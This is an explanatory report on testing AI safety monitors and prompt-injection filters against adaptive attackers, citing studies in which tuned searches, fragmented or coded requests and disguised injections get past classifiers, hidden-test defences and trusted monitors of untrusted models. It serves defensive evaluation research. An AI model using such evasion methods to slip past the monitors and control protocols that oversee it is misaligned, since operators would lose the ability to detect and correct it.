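# Evaluating AI monitors against attackers who adapt to them

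## What a monitor does and what an adaptive attack is

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that scores another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Developers add monitors to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for building the monitors that Google DeepMind uses against people seeking help with cyberattacks. After a flag, the operator may block the answer, run a check that uses more compute or hand the case to a human analyst. An attacker has to get past both the model and its monitor, which together form the defended system.

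Most monitors look good against attacks their builders already know. It is harder to tell how well a monitor will perform against an attacker who has studied it, which depends partly on where the monitor is placed and how it works.

### Where a monitor sits and how developers build one

A monitor on the input scores the user's request before the model answers. It can stop harm early, but some requests look innocent until the answer appears. A monitor on the output scores the answer alone, so it can miss harm that is only clear from the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes users who broke a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments to get it past an input classifier, then had the model answer in coded language to get past an output classifier. The answer was sometimes unintelligible to anyone who had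 not seen the request. The researchers' remedy was to score the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. For an agent, which acts by calling tools such as an email client or a web browser, the equivalent is to score the full record of its calls and their results.

A monitor can also use the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text.

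The most robust option for a monitor is a small language model with extra training (fine-tuning) on labelled examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Anthropic fine-tuned the small Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4. A quicker option is to give a general-purpose model written instructions and the exchange, and ask for a verdict. Such a prompted judge needs no training and is easy to revise, but it is expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that a judge as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of every request.

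A linear probe costs almost nothing by comparison. At a chosen layer of the network, the model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers x. Training gives the probe a matching list of weights w and a constant b. In its simplest form the probe multiplies and sums the two lists for each of the n tokens, averages the results and squeezes them into a score between 0 and 1:

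score = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ)

where σ is the squeezing function. The model computes the activations anyway, so the operator pays only for this little sum.

Developers often combine these parts. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe's score settles a case when it is very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model handles the rest. The prompted model handled fewer than 10% of inputs, yet the cascade missed fewer attacks than the prompted model did alone, so it was more accurate for what it cost to run. However, the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

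### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which a monitor flags a case. The true positive rate is the share of real attacks that score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so catching more attacks this way also means flagging more harmless cases.

A monitor's false alarm rate depends on whether a case is a single check or a whole sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. A monitor that checks an answer repeatedly as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm, so a rate per check would understate how often it flags safe answers.

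Suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day, ten of which are real attacks, and its monitor catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. That false positive rate is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that classifiers would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each day the monitor would flag nine attacks and about 1,000 harmless exchanges. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be right, and an analyst would have to review about 111 false alarms for each real attack it caught.

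The general formula for this share, known as precision, is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where π is the share of all cases that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When π is tiny, the harmless traffic swamps everything else. A stricter threshold that cut false positives to 0.01% but caught only six of the ten attacks would raise precision to nearly 6%, at the price of three more missed attacks a day.

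Published test results tend to hide this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found test sets in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. They then built a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, so a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless case about 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision at their chosen threshold was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. With the same error rates, the formula gives the same detector a precision of about 0.80 on a test set that is half attacks.

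The false positive rate describes ordinary users, who are not trying to fool the monitor, so a careful measurement should hold for as long as the traffic stays similar. But the true positive rate depends on what attackers do, so a measurement of it is only as good as the attacks in the test. If the ten daily attackers in the example learned to evade the monitor, so that it caught one of them instead of nine, the daily flags would fall from roughly 1,009 to 1,001, which is too small a change to notice from the volume of alerts.

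### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that does this for most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions divert the model from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whom the attacker works against, which is the model's designer in a jailbreak and the user in a prompt injection.

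Sources define "prompt injection" differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls planted text *indirect* prompt injection. It uses *direct* prompt injection for instructions typed by the main user that compete with those of the application's designer, and it also classes a jailbreak as an attack by the main user. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a reference page from a software security organisation, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. A vendor's detection rate for "prompt injection" could therefore refer to different kinds of attack, so a buyer should ask who writes the hostile text in the test.

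A monitor faces different threats from jailbreakers and injectors. A jailbreaker writes the whole request and reads the reply, while an injector controls only the planted text and may never learn what the model did with it. Injection works because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text that the user meant as data can act as a command.

### Two things to beat at once

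An attacker usually has to evade the monitor and also get the model behind it to do what they want, well enough to be useful.

These demands conflict, because a disguise that hides a request from the monitor can also confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right when they asked the questions plainly, but only 49% and 32.3% when they used the disguises from two known attacks. Blind guessing would give about 25%. An evaluator who counts every unflagged answer as a success will therefore overstate the attacker's success. The drop in accuracy differed greatly between the two attacks, and the researchers took this as a sign that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

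An attacker can search for inputs that beat both the model and the monitor, so the two can't be assumed to fail independently. If they did, and each stopped 90% of attacks, only 1% would get through. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how to do this search systematically with image classifiers. They merged a classifier with N possible labels and a separate detector of manipulated images into one function with N + 1 labels, where the extra label meant "detected". Any image to which the merged function gave the attacker's chosen label had beaten both the classifier and the detector, so they ran a standard attack on the merged function to find such images.

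*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak detectors were not significantly harder to beat than the individual detectors. For language models, NIST warns that a detection system may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. This would not be surprising if the developer built the monitor from a smaller, related model.

The attacker has only the monitor to beat in one situation, when operators suspect that the monitored model is itself working against them and so cannot count on it to refuse anything. They then rely on a trusted monitor, usually a weaker model that they assume is not working against them.

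### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that the tester chose before testing the defence and did not change in response to it. The usual example is running a public list of old jailbreaks against a new monitor. The standard definition of an adaptive attack comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The attacker builds the attack after the defence is completely specified and uses knowledge of that defence. The only limits on the attacker are those of the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

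An attack is therefore adaptive only in relation to a particular defence. If the developer changes the monitor after the test, the attack is no longer adaptive, and someone has to start again. Even a sophisticated attack may not be adaptive. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the best existing attacks, run with their default settings, are tuned to earlier defences and may fail against a new one for uninteresting reasons. They consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". Such a test can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is robust.

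Many evaluators still test only against attackers who don't adapt. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that only one included adaptive attackers. Their own experiments also assume an injector who doesn't adapt, so their figure of 12.2 false alerts for each true one is for an easy opponent. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, think language-model defences are tested less well now than image classifiers were a decade ago.

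### The image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

That comparison refers to research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label these images correctly had had little success, and researchers turned to detecting and rejecting the images instead.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors and evaded them all. Two had been trained on adversarial images, and on handwritten digits they caught 98.5% and 98% of strong attacks by someone unaware of the detector. When the attacker took the detector into account, the attack succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than before. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

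The next year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the accepted defences that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but had no mathematical proof. They circumvented seven, six of them completely. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The seven defences had made the gradient less useful to attackers, by accident or design, without fixing the underlying weakness. One team had randomly resized and padded each image, and thought an attack over the full range of random choices was computationally impossible. The team's own strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced its accuracy to zero. The two defences they did not circumvent both trained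 the classifier on adversarial examples.

By 2020 researchers seemed to have taken this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They then circumvented thirteen out of thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, without needing any new techniques. They had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a failure rate for the whole field. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each attack must be tuned to the defence.

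The underlying weakness still exists. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using basic methods about a decade old and sent them to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the attacks aimed to make models misidentify people or to get sexual content past filters, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models.

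### The attacker knows the design

The demand for adaptive tests is based on a principle from cryptography. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which is small and easy to change, has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning, saying that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows how the defence works.

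They allow a defender to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for each input meet both conditions. A single random quantity added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A monitor's threshold is harder to classify. An operator can change it in a minute, but an attacker who sees which inputs get flagged can gradually work out where it lies.

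Real attackers seldom have full details of the system they are attacking, but keeping those details secret protects it less than one might expect. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew what type of detector was in use but had no access to the trained detector itself. They trained a substitute on separate data, attacked that, and found that the attack carried over to the original. Zhang and colleagues knew nothing about the internals of the commercial models they attacked and prepared their images on public models.

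An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to argue that none does. If that argument depends on the attacker not knowing how the monitor works, it fails once that information leaks. A monitor that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand an uninformed one. But a monitor that fails against the informed attacker may still stop an outsider with a few hundred tries, so evaluators have to state the attacker's level of access along with the result.

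## How far scores fall when the attack is tuned to the defence

Language-model defences have so far fared no better than the image classifiers did. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using whichever of their methods looked most likely to beat each one. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack reaches its goal within its budget. Developers had reported an ASR near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks achieved an ASR above 90% against most of the twelve.

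The twelve defences use a wide range of techniques, and Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used. The results therefore show how much each defence's original score depended on the attacker not adapting, but they can't be used to rank the defences.

### Prompts and training

Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model keeps following it. RPO adds a passage that an optimisation program has tuned to stop the model from complying with harmful requests.

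Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent reads emails, calendars and files, some containing planted instructions. The ASR was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attack, but rose above 95% with an automated search that revised its injections after each try. They tested RPO on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where two automated attacks reached ASRs of 98% and 96%.

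The same kinds of attack worked with or without these defences. Attacks often presented the attacker's task as a step in the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's task does not expose such an injection.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. The ASR against Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, was 100% on HarmBench. The other two are meant to stop injections. StruQ failed in every case tested, although its benchmark gives the attacker the easy goal of making the model print a chosen phrase. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attack, but the search reached 96%.

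The weakness here was that the developers had generated the training examples in advance. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist that set and little else. The image researchers had met the same problem. In their field, training helped only if it searched for new attacks at every step, and even then it protected only against the type of attack it had searched for.

### The four filters

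The four filtering defences are monitors in the sense used here, and all are designed to recognise injections and block them. PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor has a proprietary design.

Nasr and colleagues gave their search up to 800 queries per scenario. After each try, the attacker saw the filter's confidence score and whether the filter had flagged the attempt. The table shows the results on AgentDojo for four base models, along with the other defences the team tested there. Each cell gives three percentages: utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed), the ASR of AgentDojo's fixed attack, and the ASR of the search.

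| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 / 30 / 100 | 72 / 0 / 75 | 57 / 35 / 100 | 73 / 5 / 96 |
| Protect AI | 39 / 15 / 90 | 42 / 0 / 81 | 29 / 31 / 94 | 34 / 6 / 94 |
| PromptGuard | 72 / 26 / 94 | 77 / 0 / 75 | 58 / 35 / 99 | 68 / 4 / 95 |
| PIGuard | 39 / 0 / 71 | 54 / 0 / 49 | 31 / 1 / 61 | 38 / 0 / 64 |
| Model Armor | 59 / 28 / 90 | 61 / 0 / 56 | 51 / 33 / 82 | 58 / 4 / 82 |
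| Spotlighting | 75 / 28 / 99 | 76 / 0 / 47 | 39 / 28 / 99 | 68 / 1 / 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 / 21 / 95 | 75 / 0 / 69 | 54 / 25 / 100 | 79 / 4 / 99 |
| MELON | 58 / 0 / 89 | 66 / 0 / 71 | 58 / 23 / 95 | 60 / 0 / 84 |

Each ASR comes from about 80 cases, so differences of a few points mean little. An ASR of 75%, for example, has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. The ASR in the Protect AI row is also somewhat inflated, because that filter sometimes deleted the secret the attacker was trying to steal, and Nasr and colleagues excluded those impossible cases.

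The GPT-5 Mini column shows how a fixed attack can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence installed, so a vendor who tested any of these products on it would have measured an ASR of 0% and might in good faith have credited the product with that result. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases and against the defended versions in 47% to 81%.

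GPT-5 Mini is nonetheless one of the two real exceptions in the table, since the search did worse on it than on the other models in nearly every row. Most of that resistance comes from the model rather than the filters in front of it, and PromptGuard made no difference to the result. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget, such as several searches run in parallel, would also give a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

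PIGuard is the other exception. It stopped the fixed attack almost completely, but the search got past it in 71% of cases on Gemini-2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard lowered the search's ASR by 29 points, but it also lowered the agent's utility by 35. Protect AI's detector lowered utility by the same amount and the ASR by only 10 points. It isn't clear how much of PIGuard's advantage would remain if it were tuned to raise a tolerable number of false alarms, and Nasr and colleagues make the same point about filters in general.

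They also write that all the filters substantially harm utility, but their results for PromptGuard don't support this. It lowered utility by two points on Gemini-2.5 Pro, and on GPT-5 Mini and Llama utility was slightly higher with it than without it. PromptGuard probably did little harm because it seldom removes anything. It barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack, from 30% to 26% on Gemini-2.5 Pro and not at all on Llama.

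Many of the successful injections got past the filters because they looked like routine office notes, with nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user. A filter that reads such a note out of context could catch it only by also flagging many genuine notes, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. The attacks still got through when Nasr and colleagues combined several filters.

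### Defences that keep a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON try to catch injections with a hidden test. Data Sentinel gives a separate model the incoming text and a secret key, with instructions to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text must have interfered, so the system flags the text as an injection. The developers fine-tuned this model against simulated attackers and reported that it missed almost no injections.

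Nasr and colleagues used the developers' own test, which is demanding because the attacker has to both pass the hidden check and make the main model do a different job from the one assigned. For example, the model might have to sort messages into spam and normal when the user asked whether they were positive or negative. The attack passed the check every time, and the main model then did the attacker's job with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

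The injections redefined the terms of the assigned task, which left the model able to repeat the key. The attack's early attempts all scored badly, and a tester who stopped there would have reported that the defence worked well. The attack then found a few injections that partly worked and improved quickly from there.

MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the agent's tools returned in the first run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call can't have come from the user's request, so MELON treats the data as containing an injection.

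On Llama-3.3 70B, a search given no information about MELON's design still reached an ASR of 76%, because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the MELON paper and its implementation, the ASR rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the ASR by 19 points on that model.

Both defences kept the wrong thing secret. The attacker did not need to know Data Sentinel's key, so changing it even every minute would not have helped. The attacker only had to find text that did not disturb the hidden test, and could do so by trial and error.

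### Eight more defences, and an attacker with full access

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found much the same thing a few months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which agents read planted instructions. The attacker had white-box access, meaning access to the weights of both the agent and the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence.

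The experiments used two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The Llama agent looked safe at first because the original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence. Yet the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the six defences tested on it. The defences can hardly have made the agent more vulnerable, so the original attacks must have been weak.

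Zhan and colleagues also measured how often detectors caught the attacks. A detector from Protect AI, whose product Nasr and colleagues later beat, caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent. A language model asked whether a text contained an injection caught 34% and 72% of the original attacks on the two agents, and none of the adaptive ones.

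These results come from small, old models and an attacker with more access than any commercial provider would grant. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defences affect harmless tasks, so a buyer can't use their work to decide which detector is worth using. It does give the clearest figures for detection before and after the attack is tuned to the defence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of seven defences, most of which Nasr and colleagues had tested. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attacks 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

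The paper discloses a flaw in that comparison. The static figure comes from 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them, so the researchers chose 40 in which at least one fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model. Some of the 20-point rise must come from that choice of cases. It's hard to say how much without running the static attacks on the same 40.

### A much weaker attacker

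None of this shows what an ordinary outsider could do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker against ten defences and five models on 389 AgentDojo cases. The attacker had no access to weights or the filter's scores, and no information about which defence was running. It could only count how many times each injection succeeded, and it had six rounds to improve.

The table shows the ASR, in per cent, of AgentDojo's fixed attack and then of the adaptive attack against six of the defences. DataFilter is a language model that deletes injected instructions from what the agent reads. DRIFT and CaMeL instead restrict what the agent may do.

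| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 → 52.4 | 6.9 → 8.7 | 50.4 → 34.7 | 22.6 → 16.5 | 0.3 → 1.8 |
| PromptGuard | 54.2 → 49.4 | 3.6 → 5.1 | 41.9 → 30.1 | 21.3 → 16.5 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 → 28.0 | 0.0 → 5.1 | 0.0 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 10.5 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| Protect AI | 7.2 → 15.4 | 3.1 → 2.8 | 4.6 → 6.4 | 4.6 → 7.2 | 2.8 → 1.3 |
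| DataFilter | 12.6 → 33.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 14.4 → 26.5 | 2.3 → 14.7 | 0.0 → 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 → 6.4 | 0.3 → 1.0 | 3.9 → 9.0 | 1.3 → 2.8 | 0.3 → 1.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.5 |

In some cells the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues made their attacker submit something new every time, even when an existing attack already worked better. A real attacker would use the existing attack, so the larger of the two numbers in each cell is the better guide to the risk.

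PIGuard again shows the largest gap between the fixed and adaptive attacks. It blocked the fixed attack completely on all five models, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. The rise was much smaller on the newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly everything with or without a filter, so a buyer would learn almost nothing about filters by testing them on that model.

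These figures are far below those of Nasr and colleagues, who got past PIGuard in 49% to 71% of cases. Differences in attack budget explain some of the gap, but perhaps not much. When Ma and colleagues doubled the number of rounds from six to twelve on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR against PIGuard rose from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving the attacker the filter's scores and the reason for each failure lowered the ASR to 23.4%, because the attacker began to write injections that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent.

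A bigger factor may be that Ma and colleagues' attacker had to write one injection that would work for many users' requests, while Nasr and colleagues' could tailor each injection to one request. When Ma and colleagues let their attacker see which requests it had succeeded on, its ASR in the travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. The two studies also used different models and partly different tasks, and neither ran both attacks on the same system, so this explanation is only plausible.

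The attack's success also depended on the kind of task. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user spelled out exactly what the agent should do, and in 54.2% of cases where the user told it to do whatever a document says. The second figure rests on only 24 cases, but the difference is plausible. If the user has told the agent to follow a to-do list, an injection can pass for one more item, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't find any.

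The defences that restrict the agent's actions held up much better. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, then checks where every value in a tool call came from. No attack raised its ASR above 2%. Nasr and colleagues had left out systems that plan before they read untrusted text, since the planted text can't alter the plan and their attack would have failed in most scenarios. Their finding that all twelve defences failed therefore applies to prompting, training, filtering and hidden tests, not to every possible defence. But GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of its legitimate tasks with CaMeL, down from 66.7%. DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model's judgement while the agent is working, reduced task completion less, but the adaptive attack at least doubled its ASR on every model.

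Filters can also make an agent nearly useless on unfamiliar tasks. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended work, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of its tasks with no defence and 1.7% with Protect AI's detector. The adaptive attack still succeeded 19.1% of the time, about eleven times the rate at which the agent completed its user's tasks.

### What adaptation adds to persistence

An adaptive attacker usually gets many tries, so its success may come mainly from the number of tries rather than from adapting. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separate the two effects. They built 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another, for example into revealing a password or approving a paper that the reviewers had rejected. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The study had no separate monitor, but its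 results are relevant to monitors that are themselves prompted language models.

In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker had up to fifteen rounds and could read the target's earlier replies, while the target started afresh each round. In the first round alone, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over fifteen rounds, it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. An earlier abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML gives a slightly higher fifteen-round range of 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the rounds ran out, so more rounds might have raised it further.

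They then repeated three of the scenarios with an attacker that had the same fifteen tries but couldn't see its previous attempts or the replies. This attacker succeeded in none of 36 contests, while the one that could see them succeeded in 13. Two of the 13 are doubtful, because the target had approved a piece of code after the attacker repaired it, but 11 against none is still a large difference.

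In another experiment, Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences word for word. The attacks worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally succeeded on, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. This helps to explain why public lists of old attacks produce such reassuring scores, since most of those attacks were found on some other system.

Anyone choosing between these models on overall ASR alone would also miss specific weaknesses. In the scenario where the target had to protect an earlier user's password, Opus gave it away in 9 of 15 contests, and the other two models did so once each. Gemini accepted the rejected paper in 8 of 15 contests, and the others never did. Both patterns persisted when the researchers ran more contests.

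### Trusted monitors

The monitors considered so far guard against outsiders, but two studies looked at monitors that watch another AI model's actions, including when the operators don't trust that model. *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols* (Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors that were moderately reliable at telling sabotaged work from honest work became consistently worse at it when the attack targeted the monitor. *Bypassing AI Control Protocols via Agent-as-a-Proxy Attacks* (Isbarov and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reported high attack success rates on AgentDojo against monitors of this kind, even large ones.

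### Is such an attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, which a sceptic might say few real attackers have. They wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Cryptographers make the same assumption. Some ciphers do rely on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking them would take more than any current technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is far less secure.

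Operators may also care how much an attack costs, and the experiments suggest that attacks are cheap because they take few queries. Successful searches against the four filters needed a median of 21 to 93 queries, depending on the filter and the model. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The filters did slow the attacker down, with PIGuard raising the median on Gemini-2.5 Pro from 13 queries to 46, but a person could type 46 messages in an afternoon. Ma and colleagues' attacker needed six rounds, and Jain and colleagues' had fifteen.

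The sceptic's objection about information is stronger. Nasr and colleagues' search could read the filter's confidence score after every try, which most outsiders can't do. A provider may also close an account that keeps triggering its monitor. An ASR of 90% therefore measures how often attacks succeed when the attacker is capable, determined and able to closely observe what the filter is doing, and shouldn't be read as a forecast that nine in ten real attacks will succeed.

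### Is a filter worth having anyway?

Another objection is that, even if these results are right, most attackers are lazy or unskilled, so a defence that skilled attackers can beat is still useful. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They describe filters as easy to install and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, but only as one limited part of a broader defence.

Several of these filters didn't stop the simple, fixed attack either. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini-2.5 Pro, that attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard. Protect AI's detector halved the success rate on Gemini but hardly changed it on Llama. Only PIGuard reliably blocked the attack. Results also depend on the set-up. When Ma and colleagues had Protect AI's detector judge each sentence separately, it cut the fixed attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini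 from 58.6% to 7.2%. Anyone buying a filter to stop unsophisticated attacks should at least check that it does so on their own system.

They should also check whether the model needs a filter. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time without one, so the filters could not improve its resistance to that attack. Protect AI's detector still lowered the model's utility by 30 points, PIGuard by 19 and Model Armor by 11.

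Unskilled attackers who can't run a search themselves can become more effective by copying attacks that someone else's search found. Ma and colleagues have published a library of injections so that developers can test against them, and attackers could copy from it too. Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that a copied attack works well against the model it was found on but poorly against other models. A filter's value against casual attackers is therefore likely to shrink fastest where many customers run the same model behind the same filter, because an attack found by one search could work against all of them.

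## Deciding what the attacker knows, sees and may spend

Nasr and colleagues got past the filter PIGuard far more often than Ma and colleagues did, but the two teams used different models and gave their attackers different powers. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) remark in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model.

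An evaluator should write the threat model down before anyone builds an attack. It has to cover what the attacker knows, what they learn from each try, which text they can write and how much they can spend.

### Knowledge

The best-informed attacker has the monitor's weights, so they can run it on their own computer and use its gradients. If a competent attack still fails, the result does not depend on the weights staying secret.

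An attacker who knows only the design may know that the monitor is a probe on a certain layer, but has no copy of the trained probe. If this attacker fails, the result supports only the narrower claim that the monitor withstands attack while its weights stay private.

The least informed attacker knows only that some defence probably exists. Ma and colleagues used a language model as the attacker, gave it a general description of three families of defence, and left it to guess from its results which one was running. If such an attacker fails, the operator has evidence about outsiders who start with no specific knowledge of the monitor, and that evidence may stop being relevant once somebody describes the monitor in public.

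A claim of robustness to white-box attackers also covers attackers who know less. When the developers of a defence called Sabre objected that attacks without gradients were out of scope, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) replied that anyone who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

The evaluator should state the attacker's access to the model and to the monitor separately. An operator may run a public monitor in front of a proprietary model, or a private monitor in front of a public one, so "black-box" alone leaves it unclear which of the two the attacker can't inspect. If the defence uses random numbers, evaluators usually assume, as Athalye and colleagues did, that the attacker knows how the defence draws the numbers but not which ones it will draw.

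Some things stay hidden even from a strong attacker. Someone who plants an injection in an email can't see the victim's other mail or know exactly what the victim will ask. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write the attacker's task as choosing the planted text x that maximises

E[A(M(u, d, x), d)]

where u is the user's request, d is the private data and M is the model's output. A is 1 if that output contains a working command to send d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the requests and data the attacker might meet. Since the attacker can't see the real ones, they invent some, tune x on those and hope that it works elsewhere. Shi and colleagues accordingly judge the finished injection on data that played no part in the tuning. An evaluator who tunes and scores on the same inbox has given the attacker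 knowledge that no outsider would have.

### Practising on a substitute

An attacker who knows the monitoring method but cannot query the deployed monitor may still be able to prepare attacks against it. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) study this "no-box" attacker in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute monitor, searches for attacks that beat it, and only then sends them to the real service.

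The no-box attacker can still query the monitored model as often as they like. They learn nothing about the monitor from the replies as long as the provider records flags silently and reviews them later. If the monitor blocks answers instead, the attacker learns from each block that the monitor raised a flag, and the no-box assumption no longer holds. The operator has to weigh this leak against the benefit of preventing harm immediately.

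If the monitor is public and deterministic, an attacker can download it and see exactly what score the provider's copy will give any text. The attacker can test thousands of attempts offline, and the provider sees only the one that works. Keeping the threshold private helps little, because the attacker can keep searching for a lower score.

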